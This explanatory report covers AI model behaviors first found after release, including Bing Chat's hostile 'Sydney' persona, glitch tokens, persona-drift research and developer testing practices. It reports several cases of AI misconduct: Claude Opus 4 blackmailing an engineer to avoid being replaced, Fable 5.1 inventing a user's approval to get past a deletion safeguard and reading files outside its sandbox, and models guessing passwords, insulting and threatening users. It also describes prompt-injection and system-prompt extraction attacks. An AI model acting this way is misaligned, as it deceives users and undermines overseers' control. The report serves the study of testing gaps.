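# Unexpected AI Model Behaviors First Found by Users After Release

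## What is tested before release, and what counts as a user discovery

Companies test AI chat models before releasing them, but some behaviors are found only when large numbers of people start using the model. Bing Chat is an early example. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of its search engine Bing with a chat mode driven by a language model. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, the chat mode misbehaved badly on several occasions within its first week. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about those seven days, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or a user could provoke it into answers that did not fit its "designed tone". A few people had kept a session going for two hours. Others were using the chat mode for social entertainment, which Microsoft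 admitted it had not fully foreseen.

Unexpected behaviors can arise at several stages of building a chat model, and the usual tests cover some stages better than others.

### How a chat model gets its behavior

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. The developer sets the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes with these numbers rather than with letters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a tester who tries it once sees only one of them.

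Training starts with a large amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, in September 2026. Their *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model, lists the training material as a mix of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic text from other models. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

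OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer of ChatGPT post-trains its models. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. The developer chooses the signals and how they are weighted but does not write the resulting behavior directly, and a small change in the weighting can alter the model's manner in ways nobody intended.

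Post-training also continues after launch. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in the year after its release in May 2024. Each combined many small adjustments that engineers had tested separately. So one product name can refer to several different models, and a user may start using a new one without any announcement.

The last layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training, so it is usually the quickest fix. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the effects of a faulty update, whereas restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours, starting that Monday. Because the prompt is so easy to change, an operator can also alter a model's behavior overnight by accident. Stored memories of earlier chats and filters that intercept risky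 requests affect behavior too. In Anthropic's products, some of these filters pass the request to an older model, which writes the answer.

### The usual checks

OpenAI's account from May 2025 remains the most useful first-hand list of what a developer does before a launch. Jessica (2025) remarked in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, that it lacked many concrete details. OpenAI did not give the number of its hands-on testers or the size of its user trials. The list does make clear what kind of fault each check could catch.

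Offline evaluations are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule, which the developer runs without live users. OpenAI uses them for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, so they are good for checking whether a new version has become worse at something the old one did well. But they reveal only faults that somebody thought of beforehand. For example, a former lead of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing complained in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests on the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

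Safety evaluations test whether a model meets a minimum standard, and a bad result can block the launch. At OpenAI in 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. The company also checked potentially frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas like cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had some tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress and could still release a model that did poorly on them.

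In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reserved it for frontier models and for products that brought new risks, so a routine update might not get it. Red-teaming finds faults that a fixed list of prompts misses, because the attacker adapts. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own results support this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email. On a fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts at a coding task had a 0.3% chance of success. An automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios when Anthropic switched off its detectors for such attacks. The attacker's skill isn't the only difference between these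 tests, since the second gave the attacker far more favorable conditions. The weakness in the second test was in the combination of models that customers would use. Filters had diverted 95% of the answered requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Testers who attack a model before release, even skilled ones, look for what a hostile person could extract from it. They have less reason to ask it for relationship advice at length, or to notice that it praises every business plan.

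Before release, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to each new model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". They can notice that a model's tone is wrong before anyone has a way to measure it. But their impressions are hard to act on, because they come from a few specialists whose habits differ from the public's and must be weighed against charts at a launch meeting.

Anthropic's staff also use a new model for their daily work before release. Engineers with early access to the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 used it for large software migrations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such pilot use produces enough conversations to expose rare behavior if somebody monitors them. Monitoring found that Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the responses covered. In one case, a deletion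 required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation giving approval that the user had never written. A hand-written test might never have included that situation. But the work of an AI company's staff is a poor guide to what a lonely teenager or a conspiracy theorist will type.

The last tests are small A/B tests, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of real users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. These measures show whether people like the model but not whether it is good for them, and the average can be good even when a minority of conversations goes badly wrong. Bing's first week illustrates this fairly well, although it was a public preview rather than an A/B test. Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings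 on Bing's AI answers were positive.

An A/B test is also a borderline case of release, since its subjects are members of the public. Microsoft described the whole Bing preview as testing, though it had users in more than 169 countries. It makes more sense to count a model as released once outsiders can use it openly as a product, whatever the company calls the arrangement.

### How far the checks had come by late 2026

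Anthropic's recent system cards describe a broader testing program than OpenAI's list from the year before. The Fable 5.1 card covers seven areas, from weapons-related knowledge to honesty. Staff reviewed training records for signs of cheating and examined the model's internal computations. They also ran an automated behavioral audit, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as covering thousands of simulated scenarios. For Opus 5.5, the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, so testing now covers some of the faults it missed earlier.

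Outside organizations also test some models before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three that tested the November 2026 model: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluators METR and Frontier Design. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations of its summer and September models itself. Not every model gets the full set of evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may leave out costly studies for models that do not advance the frontier.

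Anthropic is fairly open about the gaps in its testing. Its alignment tests, which look for behavior at odds with the developer's intentions, focus on the model rather than on particular apps. Its September 2026 audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. Outside evaluators, rather than the company's internal evaluations, had caught several recent incidents. Some behaviors are too rare to characterize in any feasible number of trials, which Anthropic regards as an inherent limit of behavioral testing. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the November model's output than in that of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

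### Defining a user discovery

A user discovery is a behavior of a released model that the developer did not intend and that first became known as a problem through public use. The person who recognizes it need not be a customer. An odd pattern that a developer's own analysts find in production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model, also counts because public use revealed it and testing did not.

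Headlines often group three different situations together. In one, nobody at the developer knew about the behavior, which can happen even when existing test records contain evidence of it. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's outside partners saw the model read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same on the same evaluation.

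In other cases, testers notice signs of a problem before release, but the company gives more weight to other evidence. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the numbers were favorable. More tests would have helped only indirectly, because the fault was in how the company weighed the evidence it already had.

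In other cases, early users complained about a behavior before release and were not heard. Bing Chat may be one of these cases, depending on what people who tried the chat mode before February 2023 reported, and to whom. Microsoft's post on the first week does not address this.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer missed a behavior or saw signs of it before release unless the developer discloses it. If OpenAI had not disclosed its testers' unease, it would seem to have noticed nothing wrong before the GPT-4o episode. A claim that nobody knew therefore deserves some caution, especially when it comes from a company that would be embarrassed to have known.

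A user discovery involves behavior that the user did not set out to produce, or that is far out of proportion to what the user asked. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as when a person spends hours constructing a prompt to extract instructions for a weapon and knowingly defeats a safeguard. The distinction is sometimes hard to make. Microsoft stressed that Bing's odd tone took a lot of prompting, and some early users were certainly probing its limits, but curiosity about a new product is ordinary use and a developer should expect it.

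Failures that staff or hired testers catch before release also fall outside the definition. The best-known example is blackmail by Claude Opus 4, which Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* reported in May 2025. Anthropic's testers placed the model in a fictional company, let it read that it would soon be replaced, and gave it evidence that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. The public learned of the result from Anthropic's system card.

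A developer may find a fault before release and still release the model with it. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that some exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords at a login screen. In a follow-up test, all of the company's released models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess login details every time. Anthropic removed the exercises from later training runs but released Mythos 5.1 with the behavior and described it in the system card, so a customer who sees the model try "admin" as a password is seeing a known defect.

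### A skewed sample

Known user discoveries are a poor basis for estimating how often testing fails. When a check works, the developer corrects the model or drops it, and usually no scandal follows. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but comparing that one failure with the five major updates the company had counted would not give a reliable failure rate. OpenAI did not publish how many candidate versions its tests had stopped, and nobody knows how many lesser faults in the other updates went unnoticed.

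System cards fill in part of the missing record, but only the part the developer is willing and able to publish. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic mentions two further observations by outside partners that it could not describe without a third party's approval. Publicity also skews the sample toward conspicuous faults. A chatbot that insults a journalist makes the news within hours, while one that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people may never make the news. The cases are good evidence of how a particular fault got past a particular set of checks, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

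## Bing Chat's hostile persona, February 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had not yet released. It could search the web while answering and cite the pages it found. Within ten days it had insulted one reporter, declared its love for another and argued with a user about what year it was.

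### From launch to turn limits

The first users included hackers seeking the chatbot's secrets and people looking for film showtimes, according to Pringle (2023) in Fortune on 14 February. The obvious secret was the system prompt, which a model can repeat because it reads the prompt as part of the same text as the conversation. Often the only obstacle is a line in the prompt that forbids this. Early users got the chat mode to reveal its instructions and its internal name, Sydney. In a conversation with the Associated Press, it mentioned the name unprompted, denied it when questioned further, and then explained that Sydney does not reveal the name "Sydney" to users. Microsoft confirmed later that month that Sydney was an old codename, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023).

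Bing Chat could turn hostile after a harmless question. When one user asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film, it refused to list any and insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film had not come out. When the user tried to correct it, it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023). The mistake about the date is easier to explain than the insult. It probably happened because a model's training text ends at some point, and without better information the model answers as if that point were the present.

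Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, at first found Bing's chat mode impressive. Then it complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it grew more hostile. Allyn (2023), who interviewed O'Brien for NPR, recorded a long list of defects it attributed to him, including "ugly face, bad teeth, too short". It then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's written report, as carried by the public broadcaster GBH.

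The New York Times ran columnist Kevin Roose's long conversation with Bing's chat mode on its front page that week. The chat mode told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. At one point Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. GBH recounts that the chat mode gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then returned to the earlier theme: "I just want to love you".

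Microsoft published its post about the first week on the evening of 15 February. Two days later, it limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text so it could no longer influence the answers. Microsoft promised to explore raising the limits and later raised them.

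Mollman found that the chat mode had also begun to refuse questions about its feelings or about Sydney. It replied with a stock apology and a statement that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

### Two explanations, and some quarrels they do not fit

In its post about the first week, Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said the model sometimes adopted the user's tone, though only after a lot of prompting.

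Both explanations are plausible because a language model predicts each new token from text that includes its own earlier replies. Once a transcript contains a quarrel, further quarreling becomes more likely, and each new insult strengthens the pattern. A long session allows more turns for this to happen. Roose's conversation fits this account fairly well, since it was long and had become personal.

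Microsoft's explanation fits the insults less well. The chat mode became defensive with the Associated Press after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes, far fewer than the 15 Microsoft had cited. The *Avatar* exchange began with a request for cinema times, and Engadget's account doesn't suggest that the user was rude first. In both cases the user had contradicted the chat mode or raised its errors. Microsoft had acknowledged before the launch that it would get facts wrong, and it is normal for users to challenge a search engine when it does.

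This evidence is limited in some respects, because users chose which exchanges to publish and a screenshot can leave out earlier turns. Microsoft had the full logs but did not break down the hostile replies by session length in either of its two February posts. Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft executive in charge of search and artificial intelligence, returned to the subject on 21 February. In the passage that Mollman quotes, he attributed the unintended tone itself to very long sessions.

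If the Associated Press's experience was typical, the five-turn limit reduced escalation but did not address the cause of the hostility. It would end a quarrel before the comparisons with dictators, but it would not prevent an insult in the third reply. Stock refusals also restricted the subjects Bing Chat would discuss, so Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on shorter sessions alone.

The limit also made the chat less useful for some purposes. Five turns are enough to find a restaurant, but they leave little room for a long story or complicated research. In the same post that reported the trouble, Microsoft had welcomed the use of chat for social entertainment as a sign that people wanted the product.

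### Web search and the chatbot's own press coverage

Unlike ordinary chatbots of the time, Bing's chat mode could search the web. When it did, the software added text from web pages to the model's input, and by the second week those pages included articles about Bing's own mistakes. O'Brien's conversation became hostile over this coverage. The chat mode described the Associated Press's reporting on its errors as a threat to its identity and existence.

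Articles about Sydney that Bing Chat retrieved through search could plausibly have made it more hostile. An article about an unstable chatbot named Sydney also described the character whose lines the model was writing, so if the article mentioned that Sydney threatened people, the model became more likely to write a threat. How much this contributed is conjecture, because nobody outside Microsoft could rerun the conversations with search switched off. Search cannot have been necessary for the hostility, since some users encountered it in conversations unrelated to the press.

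Live search helps explain how testing could have missed part of the problem. In January 2023, there was no press coverage of Bing's new chat mode online. If a tester had asked O'Brien's questions then, the search would have returned different material and the model might have answered differently. A model with live search can behave differently after release even when the developer changes nothing.

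### How much post-training the model had

ChatGPT, which also used OpenAI's technology, rarely insulted anyone and usually declined or evaded provocative questions. Observers therefore asked whether Microsoft had released Bing Chat with less post-training than ChatGPT, and published accounts conflict on this point.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, concluded from the contrast with ChatGPT that Microsoft had removed guardrails that OpenAI had built. Ribas had written that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Others therefore suspected that Microsoft had received an unfinished version with few guardrails to remove, and had trained it separately and in a hurry, without the reinforcement learning that had kept ChatGPT's replies even-tempered. Some of them also took a Wall Street Journal report to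 mean that Microsoft had released the chat mode without safety training.

Microsoft's people have described a good deal of safety work. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in early 2023 that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built tools to measure them (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Charles Duhigg, drawing largely on Microsoft's side, later wrote in the New Yorker that teams of experts tried to make GPT-4 explain how to build a bomb or rob a bank. By his account, hundreds of workers then compared pairs of its answers, and the model learned from their choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the step that the skeptics thought was missing. The Associated Press also saw the chat mode produce a toxic answer and erase it within seconds, so some kind of filter was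 probably in place.

The two sides may be describing different periods. Duhigg's chronology is loose enough that Microsoft could have done most of this training after February 2023, on the calmer model that eventually replaced the first one. The training could also have taken place before the launch but targeted malicious requests rather than the model's own hostility. The tests Duhigg describes concern bombs, robberies and the grooming of children, and a model that has learned to refuse such requests can still respond abusively when a user corrects it.

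### What the averages hid

Besides the 71% of ratings that were positive, Microsoft had other figures to counter the negative press coverage. Only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages, and the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful of examples" in a preview that had reached a million testers, GBH reported.

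Each rating applies to a single answer, and users choose whether to give one. The 71% figure also covered AI answers in general, so the remaining 29% combined threats with ordinary errors such as wrong football scores. Some hostile replies may have received a thumbs-up from users who were pleased to have provoked the chatbot.

Microsoft located the trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, which were probably more common than the 1% that reached 50 messages. If Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages, 50 messages contain 25 questions, so every conversation that long also had at least 15 questions. Even 1% of the conversations in a large preview is a lot. If each of a million testers had held only one conversation, 10,000 of them would have reached 50 messages.

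Mehdi's comparison has a different weakness. He compared published cases with everyone who had access, but most people who receive a strange reply do not write to a newspaper about it, so his handful of cases is at best a minimum.

### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. According to Mollman, when she warned the chatbot that she might report it, it answered that nobody would listen to her and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another line from the thread, "I am beyond your feedback."

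The prediction that nobody would listen was nearly right. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood and asked whether the post was about Bing. Nothing more came of it until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information cartography firm Nomic, drew attention to the thread.

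One day earlier, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft manager responsible for advertising and web services, had claimed on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Matsakis, Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic. But she posted them almost three months before the American press reports they closely resemble, so they cannot have been copied from those reports. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, at first thought the thread was a hoax but later decided it was real.

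The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* goes further than this evidence when it infers from the trials in India and Indonesia that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched anyway. The thread proves that a warning reached the company's forum, but not that anyone with a say over the launch had read it. The representative's confusion suggests that Microsoft had no working process for passing forum reports to its engineers. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but argued that they should have known the general risk after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016, within 24 hours of its release, because it had started to post racist and sexist messages.

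A limited trial had turned up much the same behavior before the public launch, but Microsoft lost the report. Its executives presented the episode as something that only a public launch could have revealed. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", which may be true.

### GPT-4 in India and the safety board

It remains unclear whether the chatbot that answered Gupta ran on the model Microsoft launched in February. If it did, the company had almost three months' warning about that model. If it ran on an older one, the hostility probably came from something the two versions shared, such as the instructions or the examples used to train the Sydney persona.

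In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This described only how the trial began and left open which model the company was using there two years later. A reader would still naturally conclude from it that nobody in India had used the new model before the launch.

In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI warned that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. So OpenAI had foreseen the general problem, though the report does not establish that anyone there predicted insults or declarations of love.

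The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such decisions. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or their use in further products. It said GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

Former OpenAI employees later disputed this account. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that, in the view of some people at the company, Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* On 8 August 2024, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Citing press reports, they wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before the safety board approved it, and that the company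 had first denied this and then reversed itself.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added details about the trial in a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* The Indian outlet Madhyamam summarized them in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the deployment at the time. This is consistent with OpenAI having advised against the test only if Microsoft asked first and then went ahead without telling the leadership.

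The sources disagree about when Microsoft admitted the trial. Madhyamam says that Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, had told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, and that the company confirmed the trial after the 2026 New Yorker article. But Warren and Trahan referred to "Microsoft's admission" in August 2024, so Microsoft must have first admitted the trial at least 20 months earlier than Madhyamam says, even if it repeated the admission in 2026.

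Given that admission, the February 2023 statement looks incomplete at best. It did not rule out a GPT-4 trial in 2022, but it drew attention to older models when people were asking whether Microsoft had known about the new one. The claim that GPT-4 went through the safety board also holds only in a weaker sense, since a review after the Indian trial could not have protected the people who had already used the model.

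A timely review probably would not have caught the hostile persona. According to Microsoft, the reviews include finding out what a model can do, which is different from how it behaves when a user contradicts it. Having someone read the complaints from the trial, whichever model was answering, would have been a more useful safeguard.

### Later research on unstable personas

In 2023, outsiders could only guess why a chatbot would abandon its usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this change, based on a study of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal numbers researchers can inspect.

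The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost. For each character, they generated 1,200 answers, kept those in which the model played the part, and averaged the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while writing. They did the same for answers in the model's ordinary manner. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the ordinary average, which gave a direction they named the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model was to its default persona when it wrote the reply.

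The researchers then tested whether the direction affects behavior by adding numbers to the activations to push the models away from the Assistant end. The models became more willing to take on other identities. Qwen, which normally introduced itself as a language model even when told to act as an economist, now claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Some of Sydney's messages to Roose were also theatrical, but that does not prove they had a similar cause.

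Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the persona without such interference by having another model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like subjects, and the philosophy of AI. For each subject, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. All three tested models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing but drifted well away from it in therapy and philosophy, even though the simulated users weren't trying to break a safeguard.

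The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers concluded that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the default persona in place. Models drifted from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of their inner experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

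This explanation fits the reports about Bing better than session length does. O'Brien was asking the chat mode about its own conduct, so a handful of questions could have been enough to cause drift. Roose's question about rakes was the kind of practical request that restores the default persona, and it did so for one reply. Length still matters indirectly, because people rarely begin with their most intimate questions. A limit of five turns would prevent some drift, but only by ending conversations before users reached the difficult subjects.

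The results also bear on the dispute about Microsoft's post-training. All three models had been post-trained but still drifted. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training moves a model toward a persona but ties it there only loosely. If they are right, Sydney's behavior is weaker evidence that Microsoft skipped this stage than it seemed in 2023.

Drift makes harm more likely, though not certain. In a further experiment, a model playing one of the 275 roles answered an innocent question and then a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant. Ordinary users are also at risk, as became clear in 2025 when ChatGPT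 reinforced delusions in long conversations.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which adjusts the model's activations while it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the values it had recorded, roughly where the default persona lies, and applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

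Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a role to elicit them. It did not lower scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Unlike a turn limit, it does not restrict the length of a conversation. But the prompts were deliberate attacks, and the test measured whether the model gave harmful answers, so the result does not show how many of Sydney's insults capping would have prevented.

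## Glitch tokens in GPT-2, GPT-3 and later models

On 5 February 2023, two outside researchers reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) that ChatGPT could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". They listed 141 candidates for similar failures. Most looked like usernames or scraps of computer code, and OpenAI's models responded to them with evasions, unrelated words and sometimes insults. People soon called them glitch tokens, meaning entries in a model's vocabulary that cause erratic output because they rarely or never appeared in its training text.

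The glitch tokens took years to attract attention, whereas newspapers reported Bing's insults within ten days of its launch. The tokens were already in the vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-3 used the same vocabulary.

### Odd names at the center of the clusters

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were developing a method for generating prompts at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Given a word, their program searched for the input most likely to make a model write that word next. The search adjusts embeddings in small steps, so it works only if related tokens have similar embeddings. The researchers checked this with k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own center, and found that related tokens do have similar embeddings.

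Many of the groups made sense. To see what a group had in common, the researchers looked up the token closest to its center, expecting a typical member. Across repeated runs, they kept getting the same few strings, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). These tokens rarely belonged to the group whose center they were closest to.

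The two researchers found that many of the strange tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257. They saw this in GPT-J, an independent model that uses OpenAI's vocabulary and whose weights anyone can inspect. A token near the overall average is fairly close to every group's center, which probably explains why the same names kept appearing. The first guess, that the strange tokens had the smallest embeddings, meaning the ones closest to zero, was wrong.

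The researchers found little about the names in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". It reliably turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " Smartstocks" into "Followers", although a couple of weeks later its answer for " TheNitromeFan" had changed to "406". With most of the strange tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

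Because ChatGPT offered no control over its settings and changed from day to day, the researchers switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote 12 variants of a polite request to repeat a string. They expected the model to manage this simple task, but it often replied that it could not hear them or that they were not authorized to access the information. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." For " petertodd", it spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. These examples are a selection from many thousands of answers, so they do not show how common the insults were.

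Some of the answers also varied when they should have been identical. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0. The probabilities that a model assigns to the possible next tokens come from scores, one score z for each token in the vocabulary:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and all the others are far behind. The software picks the first token about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 73% of the time at 0.1. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time.

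Even when GPT-3 was set to always choose the highest-scoring token, it often responded differently to the same prompt if the prompt contained a glitch token. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, which causes tiny errors that can differ from one run to the next. These are normally too small to change which token has the highest score. But if a model has no good continuation and several tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can decide between them, and the rest of the response then differs too. This explanation fits what Rumbelow and Watkins saw, but they could not test it because they had no access to GPT-3's scores.

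GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so their failure to repeat a string on request proved little. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) therefore used prompts that showed three examples of a string followed by the same string, then gave a fourth string for the model to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but it copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The smallest GPT-2 model copied 18 of the glitch tokens and the largest copied 43, while both copied more than 80 of the English words and more than 80 of the nonsense strings.

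To a person, the nonsense strings look at least as strange as "EStreamFrame". But the tokenizer splits them into short, common tokens that the model has seen many times, while "EStreamFrame" reaches the model as one unfamiliar token.

### How a username becomes a token

Developers usually build a vocabulary with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, or more precisely the bytes in which computers store them. It finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a sample of text and merges that pair into a new token. It then repeats the process, treating the new token as a unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The program that splits text into these tokens is called the tokenizer.

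In an invented sample, the username "kex" occurs 50 times, the word "at" 30 times and the word "an" 20 times, and the vocabulary has room for three merges. The pairs k-e and e-x both occur 50 times. If the procedure takes the first pair in a tie, the first merge produces "ke". The second merge joins "ke" and "x", which occur together 50 times, to make "kex", and the third produces "at". The vocabulary is now full, so the model will read "kex" as one token and the ordinary word "an" as two.

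The example also leaves "ke" as a useless token, since it stays in the vocabulary even though every "ke" in the sample is now part of "kex". The same thing happened in GPT-2, where " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. One commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* noted that neither occurs in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the text OpenAI trained GPT-2 on.

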